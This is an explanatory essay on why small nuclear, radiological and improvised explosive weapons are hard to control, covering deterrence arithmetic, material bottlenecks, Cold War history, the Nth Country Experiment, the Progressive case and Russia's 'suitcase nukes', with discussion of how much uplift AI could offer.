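# AI and easily hidden weapons: small nuclear and explosive devices, and why their spread is hard to control

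## Why a weapon that is easy to hide is hard to control

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to states or groups that lack it. Nuclear weapons have proliferated slowly, and nine states have them eighty years after the first atomic bombs. Home-made bombs appear in dozens of countries every year. Much of this difference arises because nuclear weapons programs are easier for outsiders to see. A nuclear weapon needs material made in large, conspicuous plants, and governments count and guard that material. A home-made bomb can be made from products that people buy every day for other reasons.

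Artificial intelligence could matter here because it can explain technical work to people with no training in it. It can also help people hide things or find them, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects AI and 3D printing to do both. The level of concern warranted depends heavily on the weapon and on which step in obtaining it is hardest.

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. An improvised explosive device (IED) is a home-made bomb with no nuclear component. The standard definition, in GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, adds that the makers may use military parts but normally use non-military ones. That makes the parts dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that nearly everything is dual-use to some degree.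 Governments would like to restrict the weapon without losing the civilian use.

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as welding, that people gain through practice and that is hard to write down. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) call it the "how" of designing and building a bomb, and they think AI may supply some of it. Other scholars are less sure, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes.

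Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of getting the technical work right and, independently, a 1% chance of getting the material. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. A perfect AI tutor would raise the first figure to 100%, but the overall chance only to 1%. Stealing the material would raise the overall chance to 50%. The material is therefore the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success. Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of success, or cuts the time needed, compared with the tools they already had. If a library would have raised the group's chance of getting the technical work right from 50% to 90%, the AI tutor's uplift on that work is only ten percentage points.

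### Nuclear, radiological and conventional weapons

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material. State-built weapons can yield up to hundreds of kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A non-state actor (a person or group acting without a government, such as a terrorist organisation) would have to steal a weapon, receive one, or assemble something cruder from stolen material. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) predicts that such an improvised nuclear device would be unreliable and weak by military standards, but estimates that one detonated in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

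The same committee found that the biggest obstacle is getting enough fissile material, not expertise. Plenty of information about such devices is public, though some of it is wrong. Only 22 countries have weapons-usable material, and non-state actors cannot produce it, according to the summary of the committee's full report, the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). The Stimson Center calls uranium the most regulated material in the world. The controls are still imperfect. The world's plutonium stocks, all of which must be guarded, have grown by more than 17,000 kilograms in recent years, mostly through commercial nuclear power.

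Radiological weapons use radioactive material without a chain reaction. The best known is the dirty bomb, a conventional explosive combined with radioactive material. The name can cause confusion with a nuclear bomb, whose explosion is millions of times more powerful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022) states that most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or make them severely ill, and that the conventional explosive would do more harm. The commission prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption". The National Academies committee doesn't rule out deaths but focuses more on the aftermath, when several city blocks could be closed for a long and expensive clean-up and public fear could last even longer. It also describes radiological exposure devices, which irradiate passers-by without any explosion, so nobody may notice for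 some time.

Control over these materials is looser because hospitals, factories and building sites need them. The NRC and the US states that regulate alongside it administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials, though the vast majority would be useless in a dirty bomb. The worrying remainder includes "orphan sources", which regulators no longer track.

*Countering the threat posed by improvised explosive devices* (2024), a report by the United Nations Secretary-General, lists 3,237 casualties from improvised explosive devices (IEDs) in 2023, including 1,304 deaths. Civilians made up 68% of the casualties. The true toll is presumably higher, because these figures cover only 25 countries and territories, while IEDs affected 65 between 2020 and 2023. A 2025 United Nations report on mine action describes armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Nigeria and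 Somalia using increasingly sophisticated IEDs.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that the production of improvised explosive devices takes place outside government controls, so a treaty that regulates what governments make and trade may not achieve much. It points instead to a range of national policies, including those on mining, agriculture, aviation security and the management of military stockpiles.

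No terrorist has used the weapon that could kill the most people, while the least powerful of the three kills people all the time. The National Academies committee knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a dirty bomb in the fifteen years after 2008. Better technical advice from AI does little for someone who can't get fissile material, but it could do more for someone who can already get the materials they need, even if the damage that person can do is far smaller.

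### Denying, detecting, deterring

Governments can control a weapon in three broad ways: by denying people the materials, detecting the activity, or deterring the user with the threat of punishment. For nuclear terrorism, the National Academies committee puts them in roughly that order. The first step is to deny access to the weapon, the material or the facility, because every later step is harder. If that fails, the second is to find and recapture what has gone missing. The third is to keep the ability to trace a device to its owner, which gives the owner a reason not to hand it over.

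Locks and fences protect only material that their owner knows about. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, therefore focus largely on detection. In states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the country. The last objective is the hardest because inspectors have no list to check against. The agency offers "credible assurances" of compliance but says that absolute assurance is impossible.

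Export controls also depend on detection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps a list of dual-use equipment, materials and software that could make a major contribution to a bomb, but an exporter must recognise that an order is suspicious before refusing it. This is harder for a shopkeeper selling a precursor (a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be turned into an explosive), who has far more customers and less reason to doubt any of them.

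Detection often has to work in bad conditions. The National Academies committee concluded that non-state actors can still move nuclear weapons, materials and equipment along established smuggling routes, despite the measures governments have added since September 11, 2001.

Deterrence also depends on detection, because a threat to punish cheats is empty if nobody can tell who is cheating. The IAEA says its own deterrent effect works "through the risk of early detection". It considers the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to rise as detection improves.

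### The arithmetic of getting caught

Nobody can measure deterrence well, but its basic logic fits on one line. Let G be what a would-be cheat gains by cheating, L the penalty for getting caught, and p the chance of getting caught. On average cheating is worth G − pL, and obeying the rules is worth zero. The threat therefore deters when

p × L > G

If cheating brings a gain of G = 2 and getting caught brings a penalty of L = 10, in the same units, the probability of getting caught, p, must exceed 0.2 to deter cheating. If the activity becomes easier to hide and p falls to 0.05, the penalty must exceed 40, more than four times the original, even though the gain from cheating and the punishers' resolve have not changed. If p falls to 0.01, the penalty must exceed 200.

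When a weapon is easy to hide, cheats are less likely to be caught, and in practice it is very hard to make up for that with harsher penalties. Sanctions and air strikes hurt the countries that use them as well as the target, and there is a limit to how much of either anyone can apply. A cheat may also not believe a threat that is far out of proportion to the offence.

Deterrence also depends on the cheat's own estimate of p, the chance of being caught. A detection system that nobody knows about won't deter cheats, even if it is good enough to catch them. A reputation for catching cheats can deter them for years after the equipment has fallen behind. But Allison and Herzog, who build a formal model of the contest between concealment and detection, warn that once one state successfully defies even a strong detection regime, others may try.

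The simple inequality assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even after getting caught. The word "early" in the IAEA's phrase matters because early detection can prevent that gain. If inspectors catch the cheat in time to stop the project, the cheat gains only when they fail, and the condition for deterrence becomes pL > (1 − p)G. With G = 2 and L = 10, p now needs to exceed only about 0.17. This helps a bit, but much less when detection is poor. At p = 0.05, the penalty must still exceed 38.

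False positives weaken deterrence further. If inspectors wrongly accuse the innocent with probability f, complying also carries an expected penalty, so inspections deter cheating only if (p − f) × L exceeds G. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of cheats and wrongly accuse 15% of everyone else. With the original penalty of 10, cheating adds only 1.5 to the expected penalty, less than the gain of 2, so cheating is still worthwhile. Inspectors who respond to every faint suspicion can raise p without deterring anyone, because they also raise f. The problem is worst for dual-use goods, because lawful and unlawful users look alike.

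Deterrence can fail even when detection succeeds. Everyone notices a bomb when it goes off, but if investigators trace only one bomb in ten to its maker, the p that matters to the maker is the chance of being traced, 0.1. Tracing is more likely for nuclear weapons. The National Academies committee expects US nuclear forensics, the scientific study of a captured or exploded device, to identify or exclude likely sources, which gives states a strong reason not to give a weapon to terrorists. The committee also acknowledges that a state might try to disguise a device's origin or make another country look responsible.

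Some attackers do not fear punishment at all. The National Academies committee thinks the near-certainty of attribution and retribution may deter some groups, but it names ISIS and US-based accelerationists (extremists who want to hasten society's collapse) as groups that seek retaliation, to start a wider war or fulfil an apocalyptic belief. Because these groups count retaliation as a gain, raising p either makes no difference to the inequality or makes it worse.

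States can still use deterrence against such a group when the weapon is nuclear, by threatening the group's potential supplier. The group needs a state to help it, lose control of its material, or collapse, and a functioning government generally fears punishment. An IED maker usually has no such supplier, so prevention depends almost entirely on denying materials and detecting activity, both of which are hard.

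### The weapon, the work and the intent

A weapon can be easy to hide in three ways, and each defeats different controls. People can hide the finished weapon, hide the work of making it, or do that work openly and hide its purpose.

Once a weapon is finished, border guards and police have to find it. In 1995 the Chechen rebel leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small explosive package with radioactive material, buried in a Moscow park. The authorities then found it, according to the National Academies committee. The example is uncomfortable because they found the device after Basayev, who had threatened to use such weapons, chose to reveal it as a demonstration.

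Building a weapon takes time, people and premises, so it usually gives investigators more evidence, though how much more depends on the step. Allison and Herzog explain that producing fissile material requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, whereas the final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories or scattered sites. Monitors have therefore long concentrated on the material, which is both the bottleneck and the part they are most likely to detect. This approach can fail, as it did in Iraq, where inspectors largely missed an extensive secret programme until 1991, but it gives monitors a stage to focus on. Building an IED has no comparable stage.

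Intent can be hidden even when there is no concealed object or building to find. Allison and Herzog borrow a distinction from the political scientist Vipin Narang between states that "hide", pursuing a weapon in secret, and states that "hedge", building up advanced nuclear technology under a lawful civilian programme while putting off the decision to make a bomb. Inspectors can see everything a hedging state has and still not know what it will decide, and the state may not know either. On a smaller scale, a shop assistant can see a stranger buy a common chemical, and an AI company can see a stranger ask its model a chemistry question, without knowing what the stranger intends.

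In November 2026, *US intelligence on a possible Iranian 'dirty bomb' plot in Washington*, published by Gulf News, relayed reports by CNN and other outlets that Iran was developing plans to attack senior US officials with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon. US agencies had reportedly intercepted Iranian messages claiming that materials potentially suitable for explosives were already hidden inside the United States. Officials disagreed about whether to believe the claim, whether Iran had people in place to carry out an attack, and whether it would try. Some sources thought Iran was giving itself options rather than preparing an imminent attack. The US government has not publicly confirmed the intelligence, and a spokesperson said there were no credible threats to the homeland. Iran's mission to the United Nations called the allegations fabricated. Its statement condemned chemical weapons but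 did not directly address the dirty bomb.

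## 1945 to 1979: controlling material when knowledge could not be contained

Within months of Hiroshima, American officials began to worry about atomic bombs hidden in their own cities. At a closed Senate hearing on 5 December 1945, Senator Eugene Millikin asked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, whether any detector could find a bomb that an enemy had smuggled in. Oppenheimer replied that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, he thought his "most important tool would be a screwdriver", because he would have to open the crates and look.

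That wording and date come from Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*. Oppenheimer's biographers Bird and Sherwin (2001), in *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense*, place a shorter version of the quip in spring 1946, after he had agreed that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of a bomb and destroy New York. The December version is probably safer to cite because it has a named senator and an exact date, though Oppenheimer may well have used the line twice.

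In 1950 the Truman administration approved Project Screwdriver, in which experts at the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge laboratories reviewed ways of detecting a hidden bomb. Intelligence analysts meanwhile tried to judge whether anyone would plant one. *Cold War Nuclear Fears Now Apply to Terrorists* (Shane, 2010) recounts that in 1951 they warned the president of an enemy with "no scruples about employing any weapon or tactic". *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) collects the declassified estimates. In 1951 the analysts considered disguised aircraft, merchant ships, commercial shipments and diplomatic channels. By 1960 they thought the Soviet Union was able to smuggle in a bomb but very unlikely to do so, except as part of a general war it had decided to start. In 1968 they added China, which had the bomb but no other way of getting one to the United States, and again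 thought an attempt unlikely. In 1970 they considered whether China might plant a weapon made to look Soviet in order to start a war between its two rivals.

The analysts' confidence fits the deterrence inequality. A single bomb discovered before an attack could have justified an immediate American strike on the Soviet Union. With a penalty that large, even a small chance of getting caught was enough to deter the Soviets.

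J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, was less confident. In August 1954 customs officers began using secret radiation detectors in an operation called Project Doorstop. They put five of their six large machines in New York and the other in San Antonio, because Soviet-bloc diplomats could enter the country at only a few places and planners expected them to carry a bomb's vital parts in sealed diplomatic bags. As far as the public record shows, the detectors found no bombs in sixteen years. Uranium ore and quack medical devices containing radium set them off. Soviet-bloc diplomats also set them off at least twice, but State Department rules barred customs officers from opening a sealed bag or delaying its courier, so they could only telephone the FBI.

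### Weapons one person could carry

The first atomic bombs were far too heavy to carry, so the early fear was largely that agents already in the country would assemble one from parts. By the end of the 1960s both superpowers had built nuclear weapons that one soldier could carry on his back. The American version, the Special Atomic Demolition Munition, was meant to destroy bridges, tunnels and mountain passes in the path of an advancing army. Neither government has ever acknowledged having the "suitcase nuke" of spy thrillers, a weapon that would fit in an ordinary suitcase.

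These weapons made the fear more concrete, because a smuggler who got hold of a missing one would not need a team of agents to assemble it. That is why a Russian general's claim in 1997 that some Soviet devices were unaccounted for caused such alarm. But making the weapons so small had taken two governments with large laboratories and hundreds of nuclear tests, so a terrorist who wanted one would almost certainly have to steal it.

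According to Shane, the fear of Soviet smuggling had begun to fade in the late 1950s because intercontinental missiles posed a far greater threat of surprise attack. After Palestinian gunmen attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics, American officials turned their attention to terrorists, who had no missiles and no cities to lose in retaliation. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a specified place. The rushed response led to the creation of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of laboratory scientists who would leave their ordinary jobs to hunt for a device. By 1996 the team had evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents and gone out on only about a dozen. Richelson describes the others as hoaxes.

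*Intelligence Estimates of Nuclear Terrorism* (Zenko, 2006) reviewed five decades of estimates and found that officials had worried throughout about a clandestine nuclear attack. Nobody in that time found a dependable way to search a country for a bomb, so governments needed to stop the weapon earlier.

### The 1946 case for controlling uranium

The most influential argument about where to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Five consultants to the US State Department produced it after seven weeks of work on the problem in early 1946. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw the work and the consultants' chairman. Oppenheimer supplied the nuclear physics, and his colleagues ran a telephone company, a public power authority and parts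 of two industrial firms.

The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require many of the same steps, so an inspector inside a plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant of one type would take 300 inspectors, who would need to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that operated on a principle they had never heard of. As long as rival nations ran the plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

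The consultants were more hopeful about the physics, because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction and they did not expect further discoveries to change that. The world therefore had to watch only a limited number of places. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report divided the making of a bomb into three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and turning that into a weapon. It classed any activity that could solve one of the three as "dangerous", even if the other two remained unsolved. It proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including most research and some power generation.

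Ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. If only the international authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a "red light" as soon as it opens, and inspectors do not have to work out what it is for, as they would if nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues wanted such signals to come early enough for other countries to act.

Making the activity itself illegal makes false accusations rare, because an honest state has no mine to explain. In the earlier example, inspectors caught 30% of cheats but wrongly accused 15% of everyone else. With a penalty of 10, cheating therefore added only 1.5 to the expected penalty, less than the gain of 2. If false accusations fall to zero, cheating adds 3, which is more than the gain, even though the inspectors are no better at finding mines.

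The plan relied little on secrecy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumes that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear", and that sharing information would only bring the date forward. Dean Acheson's committee, which passed the report to the secretary of state, estimated that the first round of disclosures might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five. This is an early and quite modest estimate of what people now call uplift. The committee also doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build the weapons in five years without the disclosures.

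The consultants knew that their argument could weaken with time. The enrichment plants of 1946 were hard to hide because they were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but added that "it is not a law of nature". They wanted the authority to do its own research partly so that it would be the first to know if that changed. Their reasoning also applies to home-made bombs, which are close to the case of clay because their ingredients are common, so there is no short list of places to watch.

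### From ownership to inspection

No international authority ever took over the mines. The United States put a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949 and British scientists in 1952.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would help other countries use atomic energy for civilian purposes. The proposal was nearly the opposite of the 1946 plan and rested on a different view of the danger. *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101.org, traces the change to NSC 68, a 1950 US strategy paper which predicted that the Soviet Union would attack only when it had enough weapons to destroy about 100 leading American cities. If an enemy needs an arsenal that size, the loss of enough material for one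 or two bombs is less alarming. That reasoning made some sense when the enemy was a superpower, but much less for a small state and none for a terrorist group, which might want only one bomb.

The programme spread the capacity for nuclear power, which also increased the potential for new weapons states (National Security Archive, 2005). In June 1957 American intelligence agencies produced the first of many estimates of which countries might develop nuclear weapons next.

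The IAEA opened that same year and carried out half of the 1946 plan. Its inspectors concentrate on nuclear material, as Barnard and colleagues had advised, but states and companies own the mines and run the plants. The world therefore relies on inspection under an arrangement in which the consultants thought inspection alone would fail.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made this arrangement general. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the members that already had weapons promised to pursue disarmament. Safeguards give inspectors much less authority over design work that involves no nuclear material, and the treaty does not prohibit a physicist from reading about bombs.

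In 1974, India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Proliferation was slower than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of 1979 six countries had openly tested a device, and Israel was widely thought to have weapons too. The control of material probably helped to slow the spread, as did American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

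### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in 1960, analysts who had worried about the "fourth country" began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number of others. They knew that fissile material was expensive, but were less sure how long a country without access to American secrets would need to design a weapon. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, a centre of American weapons design, decided to find out by experiment. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment, much of it heavily censored.

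The laboratory began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. None of them had worked on weapons or seen classified information about them. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, large enough that even a few such weapons would give a small country more influence in foreign affairs.

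They could use anything in the open literature, and the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical support, but they had to avoid classified information. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, because an expert's facial expression could reveal that an idea was bad. Doctors in drug trials avoid knowing which patients received the drug for a similar reason.

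The experiment was supposed to last one year but took three, and required about three person-years of work. The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, later remarked that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results. The design's "hypothetical test" took place in April 1967, entirely on paper.

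Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn whether their design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. By Dobson's account, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who had edited their report, told them that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A truck or an aeroplane could have carried the device, but it was not a portable weapon.

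The three physicists produced a design but built nothing. They assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops, and they did not have to obtain fissile material. Making that material would have required a national industry. An appendix to their report estimated that the plants would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

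They were also in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively. The three also knew that a bomb was possible, which was a large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had not been sure. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was simply that the thing went off, and everyone had known that since Hiroshima (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear*).

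Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that the experiment proves much less about how easy it is to design a nuclear weapon than people often claim. The released report omits the passages that would show whether the design was any good. In what survives of Eby and Germain's review, the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Dobson and Selden had no test explosions to calibrate their methods against, while American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had thousands. The best evidence of success that Wellerstein could find was Frank's remark, which a newspaper printed more than 35 years later and which could cover a wide range of yields. Wellerstein's own hunch was that the design would have yielded a few kilotons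 at most.

Wellerstein also objects to using the experiment as evidence about terrorism. The physicists were acting as a small state that wanted a respectable military weapon. A terrorist group might accept a far weaker explosion, as the weapons designer Ted Taylor warned in the 1970s, and would have little reason to take on such a difficult problem.

The documents published in 2025 weaken part of this critique, because they show that the claim of success does not depend only on someone's memory decades later. When Frank introduced the briefings in the 1960s, he said the experiment's success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. A State Department notice from the same period called the physicists' design "workable". But both statements trace back to the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the technical evidence is still secret. Most likely, the device would have exploded,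 and its designers could not have known how powerfully.

The experiment is also a baseline for judging AI. Three able physicists produced their design with a library and the computers of the 1960s, so an AI model that could guide similar people to a similar design would mainly save them time.

### Secret from birth

All three physicists received "Q" clearances, the kind required for nuclear weapons design information, although nobody was to show them any. They needed the clearances because anything they worked out about weapons design would be "born classified", meaning secret under the law from the moment they thought of it.

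The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called "restricted data", which is secret unless the government decides to release it. The category covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides that a particular document needs protection. On the government's reading, restricted data includes even information that a private citizen works out alone, without ever seeing an official document.

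This fits awkwardly with American leaders' declaration in November 1945 that secrecy offered no adequate defence. The best argument for secrecy is that even a temporary delay has value. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had accepted that sharing any part of America's knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, could speed up a rival's programme. But a secret that outsiders can rediscover protects little, and the government can't defend it without confirming which of their guesses are right.

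In March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland, who had no security clearance, had assembled his account from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons without protecting anyone. The government argued that even if many of the facts were already public individually, the assembled account was restricted data and could do serious harm. AI models raise the same worry because they can collect scattered public facts for anyone who asks.

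Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on 26 March because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, and he recognised that making such a bomb takes far more than an explanation. He reasoned that he could lift the order later if it proved to be a mistake, but that a nuclear war could not be undone.

A researcher for the defence then found that a library at Los Alamos had kept reports containing some of the supposedly secret information on its open shelves. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. These disclosures undermined the government's case, so it dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ever ruled on whether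 the government may ban the publication of information that private citizens have worked out for themselves, so the doctrine still stands but remains largely untested.

The article probably posed little danger. Dobson and Selden had written in the 1960s that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion. The article could have helped only a country that already had a serious weapons programme, and such a country had plenty of physicists of its own.

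### Skill that does not fit on paper

The dispute between Morland and the government makes sense only if the important knowledge about a bomb can be written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, later questioned that in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that much of the essential knowledge is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains that they contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file.

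MacKenzie and Spinardi's best example is Los Alamos. In a summary for The Independent, they describe how physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, first expected the fissile material to be the difficult part and the bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because its work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

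Frank had made a similar point at Livermore in the 1960s. He expected most technical people to agree that knowledge and understanding are much harder to transfer than the basic facts that stolen blueprints might convey. After the war, many people had instead believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stop designing, and retire without training successors, their tacit knowledge will be lost. The documents would remain, but a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapon rather than just copy it. In that limited sense, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

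The history is hard to interpret. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos by 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to work there, did not test one until 1952. Missing skills may explain part of the delay, but both countries also had to build plants to produce fissile material, which alone takes years.

People can also relearn what others have forgotten. Nobody had designed a nuclear weapon when scientists arrived at Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, yet they tested one in July 1945, with exceptional talent and almost unlimited money. Missing tacit knowledge therefore looks more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it permanently. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else such a government would need, including fissile material, chemists, specialists in electronics, and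 institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A small group would be unable to obtain most of these, and would also have more trouble making up for missing skills.

The skill a weapon requires also depends on how well it has to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on the recollections of professional designers, whose governments expected weapons to perform as predicted. A group willing to accept an unreliable device needs less skill, though still some. The Nth Country physicists, isolated from the experienced designers in the same building, produced a detailed design but never had to make the device, which is the stage where practical skill matters most. Whether AI can supply that skill is now in dispute.

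Selden later worked in weapons development and became chief scientist of the US Air Force. After the September 2001 attacks, an interviewer asked him whether terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. He thought it was certainly possible, if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

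## 1991 to 2018: missing weapons, border detectors and estimates of nuclear terrorism

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and only two years earlier it had kept weapons in all fifteen of its republics. American officials had spent much of the Cold War asking whether a small country could design a bomb without help. Now they worried that someone could buy a finished weapon, or the fissile material for one, from an officer who could no longer live on his pay. The problem had become whether the people guarding the weapons and material knew exactly what they had and could keep control of it.

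### General Lebed's missing bombs

In the autumn of 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for dozens of portable nuclear weapons. He repeated the charge on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, and the weapons became famous as "suitcase nukes". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, reconstructed the story from public sources in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002).

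In 1996, Lebed heard that the separatist government of Chechnya had some small nuclear weapons. He set up a commission under an assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to check. By Lebed's account, the commission could find only 48 weapons out of 132, which left 84 missing. He then changed the total several times, ending up somewhere between 100 and 500. He also conceded that the report about Chechnya was false.

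Alexei Yablokov, a prominent Russian environmentalist, backed Lebed and said that the Soviet Union had made 700 such weapons and given them to the KGB, so the defence ministry would have no record of them. Sokov was sceptical, partly because 700 was also the size of the Soviet stockpile of nuclear mines, a different class of weapon, and Yablokov may have confused the two.

The official denials weren't very convincing. One official said that the weapons had never existed, but that if they had, they would have been very expensive to maintain. A spokesman for the atomic energy ministry flatly denied their existence in one interview, but said in another that the Soviet Union had produced "very small nuclear weapons" and that a technically advanced state could even make attractive ones. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?*, written during the controversy,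 gives further evidence that the weapons existed, though not that any were lost. In January 1996, well before Lebed spoke out, a Russian presidential adviser had told the centre that the country made small nuclear demolition charges for the KGB in the 1970s.

Everyone involved also had a motive for what they said. Lebed was running for governor of a Siberian region and might run for president afterward, Yablokov had fought the atomic energy ministry for years, and the ministries would probably have denied the story whether or not it was true.

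Nobody outside Denisov's commission knows how it worked. If its members compared the records with the weapons in storage, a gap would be alarming, but if they only read the records, a gap might just mean poor record-keeping. The commission also broke up before it had finished. Denisov said that it had accounted for the weapons kept in Russia but could not vouch for any that might have stayed in the other republics, which is a much weaker claim than that 84 bombs were missing.

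Sokov thought it unlikely that any had stayed behind. The Soviet army withdrew its weapons from most of the republics before the break-up, while the troops guarding them were still disciplined. In Azerbaijan, soldiers fired warning shots to clear a crowd off a runway so that the bombers carrying the weapons could leave. The last short-range weapons left Ukraine in 1992. Relations between the two governments were so bad by then that officers from both sides checked the serial number of every warhead against the logs in Moscow, which probably made the accounting more accurate than it would have been if they had trusted each other.

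Sokov considered a loss inside Russia more plausible. In the early 1990s the storage sites were overfull, the accounting was outdated and the guards were poor. He admitted that a theft then might have gone unnoticed.

However, a stolen weapon may not have stayed usable for long. General Igor Valynkin, whose department looked after Russia's nuclear weapons, said that the small ones needed new components every several months, and other sources said every six months. The details are secret, but some of the components probably contain radioactive material that decays. Without replacements, the explosion would become much weaker, and eventually the weapon might not explode at all. Sokov estimated that a weapon stolen in the early 1990s had missed as many as 20 services by 2002. On the same schedule, it would have missed nearly 70 by now. Valynkin's remark is also some of the best evidence that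 the weapons existed, because it would have made little sense to build a stationary mine that needed servicing so often.

Sokov concluded that the stories of theft were most probably untrue and that a stolen weapon would hardly be usable. He did not consider the matter closed, because a weapon that no longer works still contains fissile material, which lasts for thousands of years. A missing bomb is therefore part of the larger problem of missing fissile material.

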